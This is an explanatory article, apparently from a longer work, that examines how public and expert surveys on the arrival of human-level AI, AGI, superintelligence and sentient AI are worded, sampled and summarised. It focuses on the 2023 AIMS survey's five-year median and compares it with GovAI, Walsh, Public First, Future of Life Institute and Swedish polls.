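# How far to trust public survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive

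## What a timeline poll asks and how its answer is computed

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a timeline is an estimate of when the technology will reach some milestone, most often the ability to do what people can do. Researchers have collected such estimates since at least the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American colleagues how many years remained before computers showed the intelligence of a human adult. Surveys of the general public came much later. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of five years for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed that autumn, with a different questionnaire and a differently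 defined milestone, gave even odds of reaching it by 2047. Both figures depend on which milestone the survey names, how it asks about it, and how a thousand or more answers are combined into one number.

### The milestones

Three of the milestones that pollsters name are defined by what an AI can do. Human-level AI can do what people can do in all areas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can handle a very wide range of tasks, and many writers use the term interchangeably with human-level AI. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, and the term covers any AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

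A respondent can consistently date transformative AI earlier or later than human-level AI. A laboratory might build a machine that matches people at everything, but cost, law or habit might then keep it out of most workplaces for a decade. Alternatively, systems with large gaps in their abilities might upend enough industries to justify the comparison with steam power. Transformative AI is also harder to date, because people recognise an industrial revolution mostly in hindsight. A poll can avoid this problem by asking how AI will rank among technologies by a given year. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

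Ability is also hard to define. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and avoided both "human-level" and "AGI" in their questions. They thought the notion of human-level intelligence provoked resistance, and that existing labels would associate the questionnaire with particular groups. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is, and the two researchers later thought they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people hold. Grace and colleagues use HLMI for a stricter milestone, so the label alone does not identify the event.

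The American survey behind the five-year answer, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), instead left "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined to capture people's responses to the terms themselves. A definition specifies the event, provided that respondents read it and keep it in mind. Without one, the poll measures how soon people expect whatever the phrase brings to mind, and two people who both answer "five years" may be expecting quite different machines.

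### The forms of question

Pollsters have six main ways to ask. The sample questions here are simplified.

| Form | Sample question | What each person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended number | How many years from now will the first human-level AI exist? | A number, or "already" or "never" where the pollster offers them |
| Free text | When and how, if at all, do you expect AI to transform society? | Sentences, which a researcher then sorts |
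| Date ranges | Will human-level AI arrive within 10 years, in 11–25 years, in 26–50 years, later, or never? | One period from the list |
| Fixed years | How likely is it that human-level AI will exist 10, 20 and 50 years from now? | A probability for each year |
| Fixed probabilities | By what year does human-level AI become 10%, 50% and 90% likely? | A year for each probability |
| Will it ever happen | Could AI ever reach human level? | Yes, no or not sure |

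An open-ended number is easy to report but hard to interpret, because it comes without a probability. Someone who types "5" may mean when the milestone becomes more likely than not, the most likely year, or the earliest year that seems possible. The two forms that use probabilities remove that ambiguity, but they require people to think in percentages.

Polls that offer date ranges give coarser results, limited by the ranges the pollster chose. Müller and Bostrom reprint a question that 123 participants answered at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, about when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, fourteen chose 26 to 50, fifty chose more than 50, and fifty chose "never". The middle respondent falls in the "more than 50 years" group, and the answers don't show whether that person had 60 years in mind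 or 600.

When respondents answer in their own words, the result depends partly on how researchers sort the answers. Grace and colleagues asked experts to write in an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and then had to fit the replies into a standard list of job families before counting them.

People asked whether a milestone will ever arrive can express doubt that may be lost when they are asked for a date. When Anthis and colleagues asked Americans in 2023 whether AI could ever be sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences, 38.2% said yes, 23.8% said no, and 38.0% were not sure. The researchers also asked how many years away sentient AI was, but without a "not sure" option, so respondents with no idea had to give a number or choose "already" or "never". Partly for this reason, they warn against comparing the two sets of answers directly.

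### From many answers to one figure

Timeline polls usually report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Pollsters prefer it to the mean, the ordinary average, because timeline answers are heavily skewed toward late dates. A forecast can't be earlier than today, but it can be thousands of years away, and Müller and Bostrom's form allowed years up to 5000. Their 170 experts gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI and a mean of 2081. Changing one of 170 answers from 2040 to 5000 makes the mean about 17 years later and barely changes the median. Public samples show the same pattern more strongly. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public named the year by which they thought it 50% likely that AI would have experiences of its own; the median was 2050 and the mean 2179.

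If the median answer is five years, half of the sample answered "five years or less". This does not mean that there is a 50% chance of arrival within five years, or that the typical person is confident. The median also doesn't show how widely answers vary. In the 2023 American data on sentient AI, over a quarter of people thought that it already existed or would within a year, and a tenth thought it would never come.

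Answers of "never" and "already" are awkward to average because they are not numbers. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages. This hardly mattered for the 50% date, for which seven experts ticked "never", but 28 experts, about one in six, ticked it for the 90% date, and the published median of 2075 excludes them. Pauketat and colleagues also left out people who thought the milestone would never happen.

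The median depends on how the analyst treats people who answer "already" or "never". In the 2023 question on sentient AI, 20% of respondents answered "already" and 10% "never", so 70 out of every 100 gave a number. If the analyst drops the "nevers" and counts "already" as zero years, the median is roughly the 25th smallest of those 70 numbers. Dropping both groups makes it the 35th, and keeping everyone, with "never" as the latest possible answer, makes it the 30th. These medians may coincide if the numbers are close together, but can differ by years if they are spread out. Anthis and colleagues describe their median of five years in one place as that of people who expect sentient AI in the future, and in a figure caption as excluding only those who answered "never".

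Pollsters usually weight the answers before taking the median. *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (Pew Research Center, 2024) explains that weighting brings a sample into line with the population on traits such as age and race. If graduates are half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. To find the weighted median, the analyst sorts the answers and adds up their weights until they reach half of the total. Anthis and colleagues used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one trait after another and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. The adjustments were small because they had already recruited people to match the census. Pauketat and colleagues calculate that their 1,099 weighted respondents gave as much information as 1,082 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for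 a trait that nobody measured, such as a strong interest in robots.

Expert surveys that ask for probabilities need an extra step. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three pairs of year and probability, which gave an estimated chance of arrival by each future year. They then averaged the curves and found that the average passed 50% in 2047. The public's figure of five years is a different kind of number, the median of single guesses from each respondent.

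### The margin of error

Most published polls carry a margin of error, typically "plus or minus 3 points". It describes how far a result might stray from the truth just because the pollster questioned a sample and not the whole population. For a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,100 respondents and a share of 50%, the square root is 0.0151 and the margin is 0.0295, or just under 3 percentage points. For a share of 10%, the margin is 1.8 points. Pollsters quote the 50% case because the margin is largest there, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). For a subgroup of 200 people, the margin at 50% is 6.9 points, whatever the size of the full sample.

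The margin of error is in percentage points, but a timeline is in years. For a median, the margin means that the true middle answer probably lies between the 517th and the 583rd of 1,100 answers, sorted from lowest to highest. If all the answers in that range are the same round number, the margin in years is zero. That can look very precise, but it may only reflect people rounding to multiples of five or ten.

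The formula also assumes a random sample, in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. AAPOR says the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys, whose respondents signed themselves up, and Gallup also objects to calculating it for opt-in web panels. Anthis and colleagues recruited through commercial survey panels, and their ±3% is the margin a random sample of that size would have.

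Even for a random sample, the margin of error covers only sampling error. Pew Research Center notes that polls also err because the pollster had no way to reach some people, others declined to take part, and others misunderstood the question or misreported their views. Pew estimates that a typical poll's real error is about twice the stated margin. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and finds that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, rather than the 5% that theory predicts. Timeline polls have no certified results to check against, and respondents are surely more likely to misunderstand a question about "superintelligence" than one about two named candidates.

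### What "reliable" can mean

A timeline poll can be reliable in three senses. First, its answer can hold up when the question is reworded, which researchers test by giving different versions to random halves of a sample. Second, its sample can represent the population, which they test by comparing the people who answered with independent figures on everyone else. Third, its forecast can come true, which we can judge only by waiting and by checking how earlier forecasts turned out. Being reliable in one sense doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a poll with a perfectly representative sample can measure public opinion accurately, but its forecast will still be wrong if the public misjudges the technology.

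We need to distinguish between changes of wording, because some of them ought to change the answer. Psychologists and political scientists use the term "framing effect", and *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates a strict sense of it from a looser one. In the strict sense, people respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions. The paper's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble.

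In the looser sense of framing, the speaker stresses one side of an issue, for instance that aid to the poor helps people get ahead or that it raises taxes, so listeners weigh different considerations. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, notes that the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to equal choices does not apply here, and that researchers have not treated the resulting shifts as irrational. Druckman counts a survey wording effect as framing in the strict sense only if the wordings are clearly equivalent and the pollster has not simply asked a different question.

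A difference between the answers to two versions of a timeline question is a framing effect in the strict sense only if both versions refer to the same event. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years should answer 50% when asked how likely it is by then. If people who receive the fixed-years form and people who receive the fixed-probabilities form give systematically different dates, that is a framing effect. Changing "most professions, as well as a typical human" to "every profession, better than anyone" changes the event, so a careful forecaster should give a later date. Some cases are hard to classify. Grace and colleagues asked experts about the automation of all tasks and, separately, of all occupations, and got dates some seventy years apart. They call the gap a framing effect only insofar as the two definitions refer to the same event.

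## The 2023 American survey behind the five-year figure

The five-year answer comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a repeated poll about how American adults perceive AI and how they think people should treat it. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, began the survey in 2021. Its researchers questioned 1,232 people in November and December of that year and another 1,169 in April and May 2023. From May to July 2023 they ran a one-off supplement about AI risk and regulation, with 1,099 respondents. Only the supplement included questions about when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. Respondents in the two main waves estimated when AI would be sentient and answered several other questions about sentience. Comparing those answers gives some idea of how much the supplement's dates depend on the form of the question.

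### Who took part, and what they read first

The Sentience Institute recruited the supplement's sample through iSay/Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other opt-in online panels. It balanced the sample against census figures for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

Midway through the survey, the researchers included an item that began with a sentence on the history of robots and then instructed anyone reading it to choose "Agree". They excluded people who chose something else. They also asked which names people had heard of in connection with AI, and mixed three decoys, including "Talos Systems", with real names such as DeepMind and ChatGPT. These checks catch people who click without reading or claim to have heard of everything, but they don't test whether an attentive person knows what "artificial general intelligence" means.

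The timeline questions came late in the questionnaire, after respondents had judged, for example, whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether the world should ban data centres large enough to train systems smarter than people. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Anthis and colleagues concede that their results might differ substantially if the questions sat among unrelated ones in a general survey. They add that a survey devoted to the subject may suggest to respondents that its designers take the idea seriously. If this affected the estimated dates, it probably made them earlier, since someone who has just weighed a ban on smarter-than-human AI has some reason to think it is near.

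### The timeline questions

Each of the three questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that…" and ended "will be created". One asked about the first artificial general intelligence, one about the first human-level AI and one about the first artificial superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number, or indicate that the milestone had already arrived or never would. As on the sentience question, they could not answer "not sure", so a blind guess counts as much as a considered answer in the median.

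The researchers defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" for respondents and repeated the definitions where the terms came up, but they did not define the three milestones.

| Milestone | Survey | Definition given? | Weighted median, without "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2023 supplement | No | 2 years |
| Human-level AI | 2023 supplement | No | 5 years |
| Superintelligence | 2023 supplement | No | 5 years |
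| Sentient AI | 2023 main wave | Yes | 5 years |

For sentient AI, the researchers reported the shares of people who answered "already" and "never". For the other three milestones, they reported the medians and charted the spread of answers. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues published the raw data in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, so anyone with statistical software can calculate the exact shares.

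The medians imply that, of the people who did not answer "never", at most half said that AGI already existed. If a tenth of respondents chose "never" for human-level AI, as they did for sentient AI, the median implies only that at least 45% of the whole sample expected it within five years. In its report on the supplement, the Sentience Institute concludes that most people expect AI to reach such levels within a few years. This may well be true, because many people may have typed exactly five, but the median doesn't establish it.

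### Why AGI came first and superintelligence did not come last

The three dates seem inconsistent with what the terms mean. The public's dates for AGI and human-level AI, which mean nearly the same thing, are three years apart, and its date for superintelligence, which should come later, is the same as its date for human-level AI.

In a later post for policymakers, the Sentience Institute interprets the medians as a sequence in which AI first becomes general in its abilities and shortly afterwards reaches human and then superhuman intelligence. This is coherent, since a system could attempt almost any task and do most of them worse than a person. The supplement gives some reason to think respondents saw existing systems as part of the way there. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave current large language models an average of 57.7 for thinking analytically and 48.0 for being rational.

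But this reading assumes that people understood "general" as a technical term. A respondent who had never heard the phrase "artificial general intelligence" could easily take it to mean AI in general, or an ordinary, all-purpose AI, and think of the chatbot that had been in the news all spring. "Human-level" at least refers to a familiar standard. The supplement did not ask people what they had in mind, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

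The medians for human-level AI and superintelligence might be tied partly because each leaves out the people who answered "never" to that question. Someone who expects human-level AI may doubt that superintelligence will ever come, so the two medians can exclude different people. Suppose nine people put human-level AI 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 years away, for a median of five. The first five put superintelligence 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 years away, and the other four say "never". Without those four, the median for superintelligence is also five years, although all nine expect it later than human-level AI or not at all. This example has an unusually large number of doubters, and a smaller number would have a weaker effect. Rounding could also produce a tie without any doubters, if enough people typed "5" for both.

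Precise definitions don't guarantee that predicted dates fall in a sensible order either. The Institute's post compares the public's dates with those on Metaculus, a website where users forecast events under detailed rules. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in August 2032, about nine years away, but forecasts on other questions implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before that. The site's question on human-machine parity, perhaps the nearest match to human-level AI, required only that a machine pass a conversation test with three human judges, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of this before 2040. Each question had a precise meaning, but the questions were not written as a sequence of milestones. The same may be true of the three phrases in the supplement, though nobody knows what the respondents took those to mean.

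### Sentient AI and the missing "not sure"

Only 10.0% of the 2023 main wave answered "never" when asked how many years it would be until AI is sentient. But when the same people were asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 38.0% chose "not sure" and 23.8% said no.

These answers conflict, because anyone who thinks that AI could never be sentient should also answer "never" to the years question. At least 13.8% of the sample, more than half of those who ruled out sentient AI in one question, gave a date for it in another or said that it had already arrived. Some may have typed a very large number to express strong doubt. Others may have gone along with a question that assumed sentient AI would arrive. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) acknowledged in their report on the first wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, that the survey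 probably implied that sentient AI was possible, and that this might have influenced people who did not believe it.

Most of the unsure respondents seem to have given a number of years anyway. When a third question asked whether any AI existing in 2023 was sentient, 18.8% said yes, close to the 20.0% who answered "already" on the years question, and 39.0% were not sure. If the people who said yes also answered "already", few of the unsure could have answered "already" or "never", and at least seven in ten of them must have given a number. People can be unsure about today's systems and still have a view about the future, but a median that includes their guesses doesn't show how unsure they were.

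In answer to a fourth question, respondents gave an average chance of 64.1% that AI would be sentient within the next hundred years. That figure is hard to reconcile with a median of five years, unless many of the people who entered short dates were very unsure of them.

The treatment of "already" answers matters even more for the headline figure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives two medians for the 2023 wave. The median was ten years among people who expected sentient AI in the future, but including the one in five respondents who answered "already", counted as zero years, halved it to five. Young adults were probably overrepresented in the "already" group, since on another question 25.6% of those aged 18 to 35 said that some existing AI was sentient, against 10.7% of those aged 55 or older.

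### A worked example

An invented survey of 100 people, with the same shares of "already" and "never" as the sentience question, shows how much the options and the exclusions can do. Twenty people answer "already" and ten answer "never". The other seventy give these numbers:

| Years from now | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

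If the analyst counts "already" as zero and drops the ten people who said "never", ninety people remain. The 45th and 46th both said five years, so the median is five years. If the analyst instead puts the ten "nevers" at the end of the list, the middle falls between the 50th and 51st of 100 people, and the same answers give a median of ten years.

Suppose the pollster makes the "never" option more prominent, and fourteen sceptics who had typed 50 or 100 years choose it instead. The public then appears more doubtful, but the median that excludes "never" answers falls from five years to four because it no longer includes fourteen of the latest dates. The median that includes "never" answers stays at ten years.

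If the pollster offered "not sure" as an answer and thirty of the people who gave numbers chose it, the result would depend on which thirty they were.

| Version of the survey | Median without "never" | Median with "never" as latest |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5 years | 10 years |
| Fourteen sceptics switch to "never" | 4 years | 10 years |
| "Not sure" attracts ten people each from the 2-, 5- and 10-year answers | 10 years | 20 years |
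| "Not sure" attracts everyone above 10 years, and two who said 10 | 2 years | 3 years |

Neither median would move if the abstainers came in equal proportion from every answer, including "already" and "never", but they probably would not be spread so evenly. People with no opinion may guess a small round number, which would lower the median, or enter a large one to indicate that the prospect seems remote. The AIMS data cannot settle this for human-level AI, because the supplement did not let anyone abstain from the question.

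### From ten years to five

The question about how many years remain until AI is sentient is the only AIMS timeline question with a published trend. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) gives a median of ten years for 2021 and five years for 2023. Both medians count "already" as zero and leave out "never".

The accounts of this change conflict. Beside the two medians, the 2023 report describes a shortening of three years that was not statistically significant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that the share answering "already", the share answering "never", and the median among people who expected sentient AI in the future all changed significantly (p < 0.001).

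A change in the questionnaire complicates the comparison further. Respondents had to answer this question with a number. In 2021 they had to type 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did, and in 2023 these two codes were swapped. Pauketat and colleagues call this a minor wording change, and they converted the 2021 answers to the new codes before analysing them.

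Conversion cannot correct for people who misread the instructions. In 2021, 0 was the code for "never". A respondent who believed that sentient AI already existed might have typed 0 to mean "zero years from now", and the analysis would have dropped the answer, which lengthens the median. In 2023, 0 meant that sentient AI already existed, so a sceptic who typed 0 to mean "no chance" would have shortened the median. Both mistakes make the expected wait for sentient AI seem to shrink between the two waves.

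There is some sign that this happened. The share answering "already" on the years question changed significantly, but answers to the plain question about whether any existing AI is sentient did not. But the codes are unlikely to account for the whole change, because the average chance people gave to sentient AI within a hundred years also rose significantly, and that question used no codes. ChatGPT was released between the two waves, and people reported seeing and reading more about AI. The 2021 sample also needed heavier weighting, which reduced its 1,232 respondents to an effective sample of 942, compared with 1,109 out of 1,169 in 2023.

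The Institute has since run main waves in 2024 and 2025 and another supplement in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes papers on trust and regulation, on imagined futures with sentient AI, and on the 2021 and 2023 results, but gives no new timelines. Using the 2024 wave, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between the national sample and one recruited through Prolific. The two-year period forecast for AGI ended in mid-2025.

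### What the Institute concludes from the dates

The researchers warn against reading the dates too literally. After the first wave, Pauketat and colleagues observed that people seemed more uncertain when they could answer "not sure" than when they had to name a number of years, and concluded that framing matters when asking about AI timelines. In its post for policymakers, the Sentience Institute also says that wording affects the answers of both experts and the public. It defends leaving the milestones undefined, arguing that experts have not agreed on definitions and that answers to the undefined terms give a baseline for later surveys as public discussion develops.

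The Sentience Institute's press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, included fewer of these qualifications. It announced that people expect AI "to come very soon" and gave the medians of two and five years without mentioning that they exclude everyone who answered "never".

The Institute argues that the figure matters because expectations show what people care about and whether they would support new laws. This argument does not depend on the figure being an accurate forecast. If Americans expect AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence within five years, the Institute says, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation in the near future. It also suggests that policymakers may have similarly short timelines themselves and so give AI higher priority.

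This argument still requires the five-year answer to reflect a belief that people hold outside the survey and that affects what they want from government. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the expert survey of Grace and colleagues, disputes this in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The post calls the figure "striking but misleading" and implausibly short given people's other attitudes. In their answers to open-ended questions, Americans don't seem to think AI will transform society soon. Most do not expect to lose their own jobs to automation in the near future, they rank many other threats above AI, and fewer than 1% call it the most important political issue.

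None of this contradicts a five-year timeline. A person could expect human-level AI in 2028 and think that it would change little, or take the phrase to mean a chatbot that talks as well as a human. But either possibility weakens the Institute's inference, because people who expect nothing more than a better chatbot have little reason to demand new laws. The supplement also measured opinion on regulation directly and found that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development, though more than a third also agreed with a statement opposing it. Policymakers who want to know what the public would support can start from those answers, which don't depend on what respondents thought "human-level AI" meant.

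## Other public surveys and open-ended answers about transformative AI

Anthis and colleagues obtained the median of five years for human-level AI from one American sample in the summer of 2023, by asking for a number of years without defining the milestone. Other pollsters have asked the public similar questions since 2017. Some defined the milestone at length, some asked for probabilities and some offered a list of periods. Their results range from two years or less, in a 2025 American survey, to "never", the answer of seven in ten Swedes in 2024.

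### A defined milestone and three probabilities

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI (2019) describes the sample as nationally representative. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the study, asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". They told respondents to include asking subtle common-sense questions, as travel agents do, and to ignore work that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. This milestone is harder to reach than Müller and Bostrom's but easier than that of Grace and colleagues, which requires every task.

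Respondents then gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports these answers:

| Horizon | A quarter of people gave at most | Median | A quarter gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2028) | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 20 years (2038) | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 50 years (2068) | 70% | 88% | 97% |

To compare the public with AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by the method that Grace and colleagues used for their experts. The average chance passed 50% in 2026, eight years after the survey. That is the nearest equivalent to the five-year figure, although it is not a median of guesses. The two results give similar dates, 2026 and 2028, but they don't show that Americans had the same date in mind in 2018 and 2023, because nobody asked them the same question in both years.

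The survey recorded a probability from all 2,000 respondents for each horizon. On other questions about the same machines, which offered "I don't know", 18% could not say whether the effects would be good or bad, and 12% had no view on whether to support developing them. It is unlikely that all of these people had a firm opinion about the date. Anyone who entered 50% to mean "no idea" pulled the ten-year median toward the middle of the scale, and the median was close to the middle.

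The public's date was 2026, 35 years earlier than the date AI researchers had given in a 2016 survey. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the different definitions could explain such a large gap. They noted that Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had also been more optimistic than the experts in a July 2017 pilot survey. Those Americans' median probabilities were 44% for ten years ahead, 62% for twenty and 83% for fifty.

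Neither reason is strong. Grace and colleagues later got expert dates some seventy years apart for two definitions, so a change of definition can produce a gap of this size, at least among experts. GovAI says that the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the text it published requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", while the researchers were estimating when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks. If we draw a straight line between the pilot's answers, the median passes 50% about 13 years ahead, against about nine in the main survey. People gave a later date for what looks like the easier milestone, so something other than difficulty affected the results, perhaps the sample.

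Respondents to a poll from the same year and country were much more cautious. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), the Brookings Institution asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. Of these, 19% said very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 23% not very likely, and 25% were not sure. GovAI's median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years at 70%.

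The question's wording may account for some of this gap. "Take over" suggests machines displacing people, which could take decades longer than building machines that can do so, and "robots" suggests bodies as well as software. The "not sure" option also matters, since 69% of people who took a side thought the takeover at least somewhat likely. We can't convert "somewhat likely" into a percentage, so it is unclear how much of a gap remains.

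### Lay readers and specialists

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked specialists and lay people about human-level AI and jobs at risk of automation. His 548 lay respondents were readers of a news article about AI, so they are not strictly a sample of the public. AI Impacts gives the years in which each group thought the chance of human-level performance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

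| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 548 lay readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The lay readers' 50% date was 22 years away, more than four times the wait in the five-year answer. Their dates were earlier than the AI experts' by nine years at 10%, 22 years at 50% and 49 years at 90%. The lay readers were also more confident, with 34 years between their 10% and 90% dates, compared with 74 years for the AI experts.

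Both groups answered about the same milestone, so a difference in definition cannot explain the gap unless lay people and specialists understood the words differently, which is quite possible. A specialist who reads "human-level" may think of tasks that machines keep failing at, while a newspaper reader may think of the impressive system in the article.

Walsh concludes that technological barriers may give society more time to prepare than the public fears, and that public expectations may need dampening. Both conclusions follow only if the experts' dates are more accurate than the public's, which cannot be established by comparing the two.

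Walsh's readers, who were interested enough in AI to read about it, gave a later date than GovAI's representative sample did the following year. This is also odd, because enthusiasts should, if anything, give earlier dates. The difference could be due to the question format, since Walsh asked for years and GovAI for probabilities, or to the milestones, which were not the same.

### Periods from a list

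Two months before the fieldwork behind the five-year figure began, the British polling company Public First asked 2,052 American adults to choose the period in which an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be first developed. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) gives two different results. Its summary gives 2023–2029 as the typical answer and 28% as the share who believed such an AI already existed, while its main text gives a median of 2030–2039 and a share of 21%.

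They do not explain the discrepancy, but "don't know" answers could account for it. If a quarter of the sample had no opinion, then 21% of everyone is 28% of those who had one, and dropping that quarter would also make the median earlier. The same publication gives the share of people who saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction as both 19% and 26% "of those who expressed an opinion", which is nearly the same ratio. If this is what happened, the same answers support a median in the 2020s or the 2030s, depending on whether the analyst excludes people who don't know.

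Public First also asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, which the Sentience Institute did not. Of the respondents, 47% chose holding a conversation with a human, 43% chose creativity and 40% chose discovering a new scientific idea, while 12% said an AI could never be that smart. Respondents could choose several answers, so we can't tell how many thought conversation alone was enough, but by that standard ChatGPT was already as smart as a human. When asked which animal's intelligence came closest to that of the most advanced AI, 29% chose an adult human. These answers make it more plausible that many people who gave short timelines in 2023 had something like an improved chatbot in mind.

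The company repeated the question a year later. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, against 56% the year before, and that 28% thought it already existed. That share either rose by a third or did not change, depending on which 2023 figure is the right comparison. Over 40% thought an AI would have to feel emotions to match human intelligence, so they were estimating the arrival of a rather different machine from someone who requires only that it can hold a conversation.

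Another American poll came closer to the five-year answer. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, polled 1,001 voters through YouGov in July 2023, while the Sentience Institute was finishing its supplement. According to AI Impacts, 54% expected AGI within five years and 24% expected it later. The other 22% gave neither answer. Among those who did, 69% said five years or less, so their median was at most five years. This fits the supplement's medians of two years for AGI and five for human-level AI, although the AI Policy Institute poll offered time ranges and the supplement's survey asked for a number.

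In August 2023, Axios and Morning Consult asked 2,203 people about a much more dramatic event, AI passing a point after which humans could not take back control. 65% said that this would definitely or probably happen. The median time they gave was again five years ("next five years", the second shortest of five options). People who estimated dates for a clever machine and an uncontrollable one separately would not usually get the same answer, so some of them may have said "five years" to mean "soon".

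### Long descriptions before the question

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the survey with the most detailed definitions in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces what respondents read. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Seven examples followed, including running a research project from start to finish and managing a company's strategy for several years. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.

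Respondents also read in the descriptions that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought the step from there to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. After answering questions about benefits and risks, respondents chose from "already exists", five periods ranging from 1–2 years to more than 20 years, "never" and "not sure".

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The release describes the first result as "the majority of those surveyed", although 49% is less than a majority. It also doesn't make clear whether the 49% includes people who chose "already exists".

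The Sentience Institute's rule leaves out "never" answers, and under it the result becomes a majority. If as few as 2% of respondents answered "never" or "not sure", at least half of the rest expected expert-level AI within two years. The median on that basis is two years or less for expert-level AI and five years or less for superhuman AI, however the institute counted "already exists".

Americans who had read about machines that match skilled experts gave an earlier date than the 2023 respondents, who had read no definition, even though matching experts is a demanding standard. It isn't clear why. The public had seen two more years of AI products, and the descriptions mentioned that well-known companies were trying to build such systems, which is a reason to expect them soon. Respondents don't seem to have accepted everything they read, since Bryson Gillette found that few thought expert-level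 AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

The survey also has an inconsistency like the one about sentient AI in the 2023 wave. Very few people chose "never" when asked for a date, but when asked how expert-level AI would be developed, 15% said something would prevent it and 10% were not sure. For superhuman AI, 23% said something would prevent it. People seem more willing to say a technology will be stopped than to choose "never" at the end of a list of dates.

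### A survey in which most people said never

Swedish adults gave by far the longest timelines. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey run between June and October 2024, which invited a random sample of 4,046 people aged 18 or over to answer online and later sent a paper version to those who had not replied. In total, 1,026 people responded, a rate of 25.4%. Respondents first answered whether AI would one day produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans", and those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

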